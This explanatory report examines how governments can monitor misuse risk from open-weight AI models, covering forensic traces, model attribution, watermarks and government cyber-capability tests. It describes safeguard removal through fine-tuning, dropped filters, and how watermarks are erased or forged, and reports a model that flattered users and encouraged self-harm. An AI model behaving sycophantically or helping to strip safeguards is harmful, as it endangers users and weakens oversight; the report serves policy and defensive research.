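# Sources of evidence for governments monitoring open-weight model risk

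## What governments need to know about open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on private hardware and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and people can use the model only through a service such as a chatbot or a programming interface. Both kinds can help a person write malware, run a fraud or plan a more harmful act, but the company running a closed model's service can see the requests. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, neither its developer nor a government can see the requests that person makes, so a government that wants to know how much danger the model adds needs other evidence.

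Most of the capable open-weight models now come from China. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Some open-weight models need specialized hardware, while others fit on a personal device. People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, note that most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and that some, like Meta with Llama, attach restrictive license conditions. The distinction matters less for monitoring, since a person planning a crime can ignore a license.

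### How an open release differs from a closed service

According to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), a downloaded model can run on the user's own computer or cluster, on machines rented from a general cloud service, or through a specialized company that runs models for customers. Running the model on owned or rented machines is called self-hosting, and the specialized companies are called inference providers. By default, the developer sees none of this activity. A developer could arrange some monitoring with an inference provider, which knows which model its customer is using, but no one is in a similar position when the model runs on a user's laptop.

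Users can also change the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Most fine-tuning is harmless, such as adapting a model to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Filters are even easier to remove. A closed service typically screens the model's inputs and outputs, but the screening programs are separate from the weights, so users who host the model themselves can leave them off.

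A modified copy is a derivative model. Its maker may republish it under another name, and others may modify it again. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also treats the number of such derivatives as a sign of how hard it is to monitor misuse. A government's test of the original release therefore doesn't cover a more dangerous version that someone may publish the following week.

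Open-weight models are also harder to correct or withdraw than closed ones, as Casper and colleagues illustrate with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user of the service. Later that year it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site that distributes models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. It could publish a corrected version, but it could not make anyone install it. A distribution site can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

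The company that runs a closed model holds the usage logs (the records of who asked the model what, and what it answered), and a government sees them only if the company shares them or the law obliges it to. Safeguards on closed models also fail, which is why Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe in itself. An open release tends to make it harder to find out how people use a model but easier to find out what the model can do, because outside researchers can test it directly without the developer's permission. After the release of DeepSeek R1, for example, independent researchers could do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

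### Capability, use and harm

A government may want to know what a model can do, including after someone has modified it. It may also want to know who is using the model, for what purpose, and what harm has followed. In public arguments about open-weight models, people often confuse these questions of capability, use and harm, treating a test result as proof of a threat, or an absence of known victims as proof of safety.

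Biology illustrates why finding a dangerous capability in a model does not show whether the model causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues noted in early 2024 that open language models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing pandemics, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies from that period had found that language models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need, compared with the internet alone. The harder obstacles may come after an attacker has that information. Those studies concerned models that are now old. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. That finding is more worrying, but it still concerns capability and does not show whether anyone has tried to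 use a model for this purpose.

Even a complete record of how someone used a model may not show whether the use was malicious. A user who asks a model to search a program for security flaws might be an attacker, or might be the person whose job is to repair the program. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about closed models, where such records do exist, noting that the company has to sort legitimate requests from malicious ones that look much the same.

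Governments also cannot trace harm back to a model with much confidence. The text of a fraudulent email may not show whether a model wrote it, let alone which one. A lack of recorded harm is weak evidence of safety, particularly when a capability is new or an attack would be rare and catastrophic. Some harm requires very little capability. Many image generators that people use to make sexual images of others without consent can run on a phone or an ordinary laptop, so a government that watched only the most powerful models would miss them. Bengio and colleagues describe the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate imagery as well documented, but find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

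### The comparison with what people could do anyway

Even with good answers on capability, use and harm, a government would need a comparison before it could attribute the danger to open weights. Marginal risk is the risk that a model's release adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. If a criminal could have done the same thing with a search engine, a closed model or last year's open-weight model, the new release has added little risk, even if the act itself is alarming.

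Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modeling in computer security:

1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without open models.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond that.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
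6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was the use of models to find software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for this, including fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and defenders could use the same tools to find and repair the flaws first. The authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. The second was the creation of sexual images of someone without consent. People had long been able to do this with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But fine-tuned open models let people with no expertise make such images of a specific person, users could easily get around the guardrails, and there were real victims. The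 authors found considerable marginal risk and no easy defense.

The conclusion about software dates from February 2024. It rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that growing model capabilities would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense. Bengio and colleagues have since reported more evidence of AI in real cyberattacks. The method has held up better than the conclusion, because later readers can see which assumptions to check again.

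Kapoor and colleagues applied the method's six steps to seven previously published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, but the studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

Marginal risk is most open to abuse in the choice of baseline. If a government compares each release only with the one before, every increase can look acceptable while the total climbs, a problem that Bengio and colleagues raise. For example, if ten successive releases each raised some risk by 5 percent over its previous level, the risk would end up about 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A sensible monitor would therefore also compare each release with a fixed baseline. Marginal risk also leaves out the benefits of a release, so even a sound estimate would not be enough to decide whether to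 restrict it.

### The evidence NTIA recommended collecting

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, carried out. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* in July 2024. The report found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and too little to conclude that restrictions would never be justified. It proposed a program in which the government would collect evidence of risks, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance, and act if the risks crossed them.

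NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes how the government should collect evidence, starting with audits and transparency. NTIA wanted the government to standardize testing methods, encourage audits and, where it had the legal authority, require them for certain closed models. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their developers published the weights, with the results made public as far as possible. For testing, it pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the center has recently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

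Government agencies were to study the models in their own fields, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and the deception of people. They would look at effects on human behavior as well as technical performance. Researchers outside government would get grants, computing resources and access to certain closed models.

NTIA also asked the government to keep a portfolio of specific risks, including unlikely ones. Each risk would have one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses for when an indicator reached its threshold. Some indicators would be technical, such as the ability of AI agents to manipulate their surroundings. Others would measure social conditions rather than properties of a model, such as how widely people had adopted a system, or whether they could obtain physical materials that would create a threat when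 combined with AI.

Closed models served as an early warning in the scheme. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA expected open models to show abilities similar to those of the leading closed models "within months or years", an interval it called the "policymaking runway". Restrictions work best during this interval, because once a capability has appeared in an open-weight model, nobody may be able to remove it from circulation. The runway may now be short. According to Hedlin, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

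An early warning of this kind covers only capability. NTIA acknowledged that even with a perfect forecast of model performance, the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify. It also stated that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from these models and respond to them effectively, and it made building that capacity a significant part of its recommendations. NTIA warned that without better research and monitoring, the evidence that would justify intervening might arrive only after developers had built or released the models.

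### Who holds the evidence

Much of the relevant evidence belongs to companies and private groups, and some of it is collected for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, a DNA synthesis company may screen its orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer has used an AI model. The table lists the main sources and the questions they help answer. It has no row for marginal risk because estimating that requires evidence from several of these sources and a comparison with other models and tools.

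| Source | Who holds it | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests of released models | CAISI, AISI and other state testing bodies | Capability |
| Tests before release | Developers, and the evaluators they admit | Capability |
| Outside evaluations and trials with human users | Universities, nonprofits and private testing companies | Capability, including how much a model helps a person |
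| Threat reports and the usage logs behind them | Developers that run their own models as a service | Use, chiefly of closed models; sometimes harm |
| Download counts and listings of derivative models | Distribution platforms such as Hugging Face | Use, but only indirectly: a download reveals no purpose |
| Customer records and usage logs for hosted open-weight models | Inference providers | Use, except by people who self-host |
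| Criminal forums and markets | Sellers and buyers, and the investigators who watch them | Use, mainly what is on offer |
| Intelligence, police files and reports to abuse hotlines | Intelligence agencies, police forces and hotline operators | Use and harm |
| Incident databases and compulsory incident reports | Database operators and regulators | Harm |
| Orders, customer checks and payments | DNA synthesis companies, chemical sellers and banks | Steps toward harm, usually with no record of whether a model helped |

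## Why misuse on private computers leaves few traces

Suppose a thief wants the passwords of a company's employees. He plans to email each of them, posing as the IT department, and attach a small program that copies their saved passwords and sends them to him. An AI model could help him write the email and the program. If he runs an open-weight model himself, several parties will hold some record of what he did, but few of those records will connect the crime to the model.

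### The records one misuse leaves behind

A person who misuses an open-weight model starts by downloading it. The distribution platform adds the download to its count, and some developers also require users to give contact details and accept a usage policy first. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study of the law on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery, notes that these steps can record who obtains a model but cannot control what that person does with it. The record identifies the model and perhaps the person, but at this point they look like every other user. If they get the file from a file-sharing site, a private forum or a messaging channel instead, the platform has no record of them.

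He then needs a version that won't refuse his requests. He can fine-tune the model on his own machine, where no outside party keeps a record, or, more easily, download an uncensored version. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for people who couldn't do this themselves. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. A platform may list the uncensored model alongside the original, but it often relies on the uploader to declare that link truthfully. Researchers can sometimes work out a model's ancestry from the weights alone, but Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons between pairs of models.

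The fullest record of the misuse is on the user's own computer. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) tested three popular programs for running models locally, on both Windows and Linux, by entering ten prompts, shutting the machine down and searching a copy of its disk. LM Studio had saved all ten prompts with the model's answers, the times and the model's name. Ollama had saved the prompts typed at its command line but not the answers, and its history file left out prompts sent by other software. With llama.cpp, the disk held prompts typed as part of the command to start the program, but none from an interactive session. Only a copy of the computer's working memory might have preserved those. The model file usually stays on the disk too, and it includes details, such as the model's architecture and size, that help an examiner identify the model.

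Evidence like this can connect a person, a model and a request just as well as any company's usage logs can. But police can examine the computer only once they have a suspect and the legal authority to seize it, so the evidence is more likely to confirm a case than to start one. Murtuza assumed the suspect had no advanced skill at hiding evidence, and did not study the traces that fine-tuning leaves.

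When the thief sends his emails, the email provider, the company and perhaps a security firm will have copies of the messages and the program. These copies are evidence of the crime, but they don't normally show which model, if any, he used. Investigators have identified the model in at least one malware case, but a program that a model only helped to write may contain no sign of it.

If the thief had used a closed service, the company would have a record from his first request. Its logs could show the account, time, model, prompt and answer, and it could refuse the request or ban him before he sent any emails. The email would still not name a model, but investigators who suspected a particular service could ask the company to search its logs for the email's wording. They cannot do this for a model on someone's laptop. However, the thief may have opened the account under a false name, and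 the company may not have recognized his request as malicious.

### Identifying a model from what it wrote

Without the thief's computer, investigators have only the emails and the program to work from. Models differ in their typical wording and layout, and a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, can learn these differences. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, gave 799 prompts to eight models from different families and trained a classifier to tell which model had written each answer. It was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. It was still right 56 percent of the time after the researchers had an AI model paraphrase the answers in full and stripped out formatting, capitals and punctuation. Open weights help with this work because investigators can generate as many samples as they like from a published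 model.

A real investigation would be harder than the experiment, in which the text always came from one of eight candidate models. The thief could be using any of thousands of derivative models, including one that exists only on his machine. Closely related models were also harder to tell apart. For pairs of Llama models, the classifier was right 61 to 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. About 95 percent of the answers were longer than 50 words, and accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers tried tasks that tightly constrain what a model can write. A two-line notice telling staff to install an update leaves little room for the patterns that distinguish one model's writing from another's.

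The attached program may not be any easier to trace. In laboratory tests, *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reliably distinguished code from four well-known models in four programming languages. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) also separated several coding models well, but its statistical test needs about 2,000 code samples and the suspect model's probability estimates. An investigator can get those estimates from any published model, but is unlikely to have 2,000 samples of one thief's code.

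Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AICD Bench*, with two million code samples and 77 models. They found that detectors performed "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar kinds of code, code written jointly by a person and a model, and code designed to look human. They consider it increasingly impractical to identify individual models and asked the detectors to name only the model family. Even a correct family name would not always show whether the model had open weights, since some developers, including OpenAI, release both open and closed models.

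### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer could watermark everything its model writes by slightly biasing the choice of words. Before the model picks each token (a word or part of a word), watermarking software uses a secret key to select part of the vocabulary and makes those tokens a little more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favored tokens and see that there are more than chance would produce. On a closed service the company runs this software, but people who run the model on their own computers can leave it out.

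Researchers have therefore tried to build the bias into the weights. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) alters the model's final layer, which assigns a score to each possible next token. The developer publishes the altered model and keeps the original private. To test a text, the developer divides each token's probability under the altered model by its probability under the original, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. A high average suggests that the altered model wrote the text.

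In tests on two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, the detector caught more than 99 percent of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked ones. Compressing the weights, as many users do to save memory, made almost no difference. After an AI model paraphrased the texts, the detector caught 91 percent of those from Llama and 79 percent of those from Mistral. When the researchers fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, the detector still caught all of its news-style texts but only 70 percent of its answers to instructions, which would include a phishing email written on request.

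Some watermarks hold up much less well, weakening under routine customization even when no one is trying to remove them. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, trained a newer Llama model to imitate the output of a watermarked one. Their detector caught about 98 percent of the new model's texts at first. After they fine-tuned the model on a subject such as mathematics or German, it caught only 15 to 25 percent of texts on that subject and 28 to 40 percent of others. Merging, which combines the weights of several models, also strongly weakens such marks, and people have published more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. The researchers' new training method raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average.

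Even a durable watermark would cover only some models. Bakshi and colleagues' method cannot protect a model whose original weights are already public. A government would also depend on the developer to run the test. Casper and colleagues checked technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of language models and several image and video generators, and found no mention of a method for tracing the model, although a developer could be using one without reporting it.

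False alarms are another difficulty when marked texts are rare. Suppose police screen 100,000 suspicious emails, of which 100 came from a marked model. A detector that catches 70 percent of the marked emails and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 70 emails correctly and 999 wrongly. A flag might still be a useful lead, but it would be poor evidence in court. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can forge these marks as well as remove them, so a mark could also lead investigators to the wrong model.

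Investigators can identify a model's origin more reliably if they have access to the model itself. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) used specially designed prompts to test about 700 suspect models against five possible originals. It identified derivatives with a high success rate and almost no false positives, even after further training. Police could use a method like this on a model from a seized computer, but not on an email. Other fingerprints compare the internal activity of two models, but fine-tuning and merging can disrupt them, according to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field.

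An image watermark can be useful even after police have seized a device. Mai and colleagues explain that it can show which model produced an image and so help establish that the device's owner made the image rather than downloaded it. But studies disagree on whether fine-tuning removes image watermarks.

### What indirect signals can add

Tse and colleagues describe monitoring after release as "methodologically underdeveloped", but they suggest some indirect signals:

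- abuse of comparable closed services, which may resemble what people do with open-weight models;
- technical monitoring of derivative models on public platforms;
- early warnings and incident reports that companies and other organizations share with each other.

All of these sources of evidence depend on somebody acting where others can see. People with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid closed services, so the abuse found there may not be representative of misuse overall. A published derivative can show that someone has removed a model's refusals, but not what its users ask for, and a thief's private copy won't appear on any platform. People can share a warning only after somebody has recognized an incident. Tse and colleagues say that these techniques "do not close the visibility gap", though they can reveal types of misuse. For example, a government might learn that people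 are using models to write password stealers, which would help it warn companies, but not how many people are doing so or with which models.

### How 200 misuses can become one report

Invented numbers show how quickly cases can disappear on the way to a government.

| Stage | Share of cases that continue | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| People misuse self-hosted models in one year | | 200 |
| Someone discovers the harmful act | Half | 100 |
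| Investigators recognize that AI helped | One fifth | 20 |
| Investigators trace the help to a particular model | One tenth | 2 |
| Someone reports the case to the government | Half | 1 |

Each misuse therefore has a 0.5 percent chance of reaching the government as a case involving a named model (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005). Identifying the model is the step least likely to succeed. If the government asked for all AI-assisted cases, including those where the model was unknown, it would receive ten times as many reports, but it could not tell from them whether open weights had made any difference. The cases that do reach the government may also be unusual, since careless offenders are easier to catch.

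If each misuse has an independent 0.5 percent chance of producing a report, the chance that *n* misuses produce no reports is 0.995^*n*. At a steady 200 misuses a year, this is about 37 percent, so the government would receive no reports in more than a third of years.

The same formula gives the largest number of misuses compatible with zero reports. By the usual 95 percent standard, a number is ruled out if it would produce zero reports less than 5 percent of the time. Solving 0.995^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.995), or about 598. Zero reports is therefore compatible with any number of misuses from none to roughly 600. If the chance of detecting each misuse were 50 percent, zero reports would rule out five or more.

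Real cases are not detected independently, because one seized computer may reveal dozens of misuses at once. That makes long periods with no detected cases more likely, so the true upper limit could be higher than 600.

### Whether few known cases mean low risk

People who oppose restrictions on open weights can argue that if the models were dangerous, there would be more known cases by now. This argument is stronger than the calculation above might suggest, because a government can notice a large harm without knowing what tools the attacker used. An epidemic, a week-long failure of a hospital network or the theft of hundreds of millions of dollars would be hard to miss. If open-weight models had made such attacks much easier, the number of attacks should have risen, even if nobody had traced one to a model. Opponents can also argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions,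 since restrictions would give up known benefits to prevent a harm that nobody has demonstrated.

Tse and colleagues apply a similar standard to loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. They leave it out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

When detection is rare, a year without reports is weak evidence that no misuse occurred. If each misuse has a 0.5 percent chance of being detected, there is a 37 percent chance that 200 misuses would produce no reports. With no misuse, the absence of reports is certain, which makes it only about 2.7 times as likely as with 200 misuses. That should shift a government's opinion a little but not settle the question. If the chance of detection were 50 percent, a year without reports would be 32 times as likely with no misuse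 as with five misuses.

For large, visible attacks, the lack of cases is good evidence that few have succeeded so far, though failed attempts may go undiscovered. It is weaker evidence about the future. Even if a government detected every attack, three years without one would be compatible, by the same 95 percent standard, with an average of about one a year. Models also improve, so the absence of attacks while no available model could help an attacker much is little evidence about what will happen after a more capable model is released.

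Victims of fraud and ordinary malware often notice the loss but cannot tell whether a model was involved. Crime totals might reveal a very large effect, but they rise and fall for many other reasons, and a lack of cases naming an open-weight model is almost no evidence that such models are not being misused. A lack of known cases is weakest as evidence about espionage, because competent spies try to keep victims from noticing anything. Misuse for sexual imagery, however, is already visible. Mai and colleagues report a sharp increase in AI-generated abuse images of both children and adults, even though many people who make such images may never share them.

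When evidence of misuse is missing, it seems reasonable for a government to demand proof before imposing a burdensome restriction on a model whose likely harms are visible and repairable. That demand is harder to defend when the first case could be a catastrophe, since the developer could not recall the weights afterward. But people who suspect hidden harm should also say what evidence they would expect to find, because otherwise nothing could count against their view. For example, if thieves commonly used self-hosted models, police who checked the computers they seized in password-theft cases should find model files on a fair number of them.

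## Government tests of models already released

A government can download an open-weight model and test it without waiting for a case of misuse. CAISI and AISI both do this and publish their results, often with an estimate of how many months the model trails the best closed models.

### How the tests work

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a typical procedure. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It needed no permission, and Z.ai could not watch the test or change the model partway through. CAISI used the settings that Z.ai recommends and checked its installation by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

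Many of the tasks involve hacking. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch for the flaw, and must write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. The benchmark's software runs the exploit and scores it out of 16. Only triggering the flaw earns a few points, and making V8 run any code the attacker chooses earns all 16.

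AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models on 70 short tasks and one long one. Each short task tests a specific skill, such as breaking a code or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI rates 18 of these tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience and 8 as requiring an expert with ten years or more. The long task is to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI calls a cyber range. The attack has 32 steps that must be completed in order, and AISI estimates they would take a human expert about 20 hours.

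In both kinds of test, the model works as an agent. A program called a harness gives it the task, carries out its commands and returns the results until the model succeeds or reaches a limit. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each run through the network. CAISI allowed 300 messages per ExploitBench task. These limits keep the comparison fair, but a patient attacker can set higher ones.

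Models don't perform the same way every time, so AISI made five attempts at each short task and ten runs through the network, then averaged the results. An average can understate what a persistent attacker would achieve. A model with a 20 percent chance of success on each independent attempt has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.8^5).

Developers of closed models use filters that block many hacking requests, so CAISI used versions with these filters switched off for its capability tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) did the same. The public can't get those versions, so the closed-model half of the comparison depends on developers' cooperation. The lag between open and closed models therefore reflects differences in ability rather than in what a criminal can actually use. GLM-5.2 running on private hardware may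 be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

CAISI tested every model only with its trained refusals in place. In a separate test of safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated criminal purpose.

### What the tests have found

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K2 Thinking on November 6, 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which it had tested earlier. CAISI's tests included two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench. On Cybench, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40 percent, compared with 73.5 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-5 and 49.5 percent for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. On CVE-Bench, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5 percent, compared with 65.6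 percent for GPT-5 and 42.2 percent for gpt-oss.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The model came close to the leading closed models in mathematics and science. It did much worse on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, scoring 44 percent against 78 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Overall, CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

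GLM-5.2 followed on June 16, 2026. CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The strongest closed models were still well ahead. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the available points on ExploitBench, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent.

AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models released between January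 and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the simulated network, DeepSeek's model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

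Two stronger open-weight models appeared later in the year, one of them Z.ai's GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced it on August 14, the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17 and ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That paper, from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, also says that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete exploits on its own. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview only five months before the paper was written, and had limited access to it so that defenders could repair software first.

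The second model tested was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, it matched Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had stayed roughly the same, but that the hacking ability available to anyone who downloads a model had increased.

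All of these results came after the weights were public. CAISI finished its GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.3, and published its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release. Results at that stage can lead companies to repair their systems sooner, but they come too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### How scores become months

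CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single score with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model receives an ability score and each task a difficulty score on the same scale. The difference between them determines the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

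odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A computer searches for the ability and difficulty scores that best fit all the results. The method can compare models given different tests if enough of the tests overlap.

A lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of 200 points multiplies them by about 3.16. If the weaker model solves a task half the time (odds of 1), a model 200 points stronger solves it about 76 percent of the time (odds of 3.16). If the weaker model solves it only 10 percent of the time, the stronger one solves it 26 percent of the time. CAISI measured a gap of almost exactly 200 points between Opus 4.6, at 999, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 800. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5, at 1,260, would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

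A tester can express a score as a lag by finding the first closed model that reached the same score and counting the days between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index of AI ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3, the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had done better in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out. Raschka counts only closed models available to the public, and notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

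Modest errors in a score can noticeably change the estimated lag. If GPT-5 scored about 800, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best closed score rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 58 points a month. At that rate, DeepSeek's margin of error of 28 points either way equals about half a month. A test that scored the model 100 points too low would overstate its lag by nearly two months.

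But progress was uneven. Of those 460 points, 261 separate Opus 4.6 from GPT-5.5, released about two months later. After a jump like that, an open-weight model can stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability, so governments should look at the scores as well as the lag.

### Why the estimates differ

CAISI's lag of 8 months and AISI's of 4 to 7 differ mostly because they measure different things. CAISI's figure is for DeepSeek V4 Pro across five fields, while AISI's is for hacking alone, and the lower end of its range comes from GLM-5.2, a newer and stronger model. Both bodies also estimated GLM-5.2's general level of hacking skill, CAISI from its benchmarks and AISI from its short tasks, and both matched it to the same closed model, Opus 4.6.

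Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides an independent estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses Epoch's own index of hacking ability to estimate that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same figure in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

| Tester and type of test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
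|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
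| Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, three newer networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |

The last two rows concern the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights were released, it was about two months behind in general ability and about five months behind in AISI's simulated attacks. A government that used the general figure to plan its defenses against hacking would underestimate how much time it had. Moonshot had offered the model as a service in October, a month before it published the weights, and counting from then reduces the lag in AISI's simulated attacks to about four months.

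CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, while AISI compares closed models with open-weight ones. This makes little difference while the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but an American open-weight model such as Amazon's Ergo would be grouped with the leading models in CAISI's charts and with the trailing models in AISI's.

### Objections to CAISI's method

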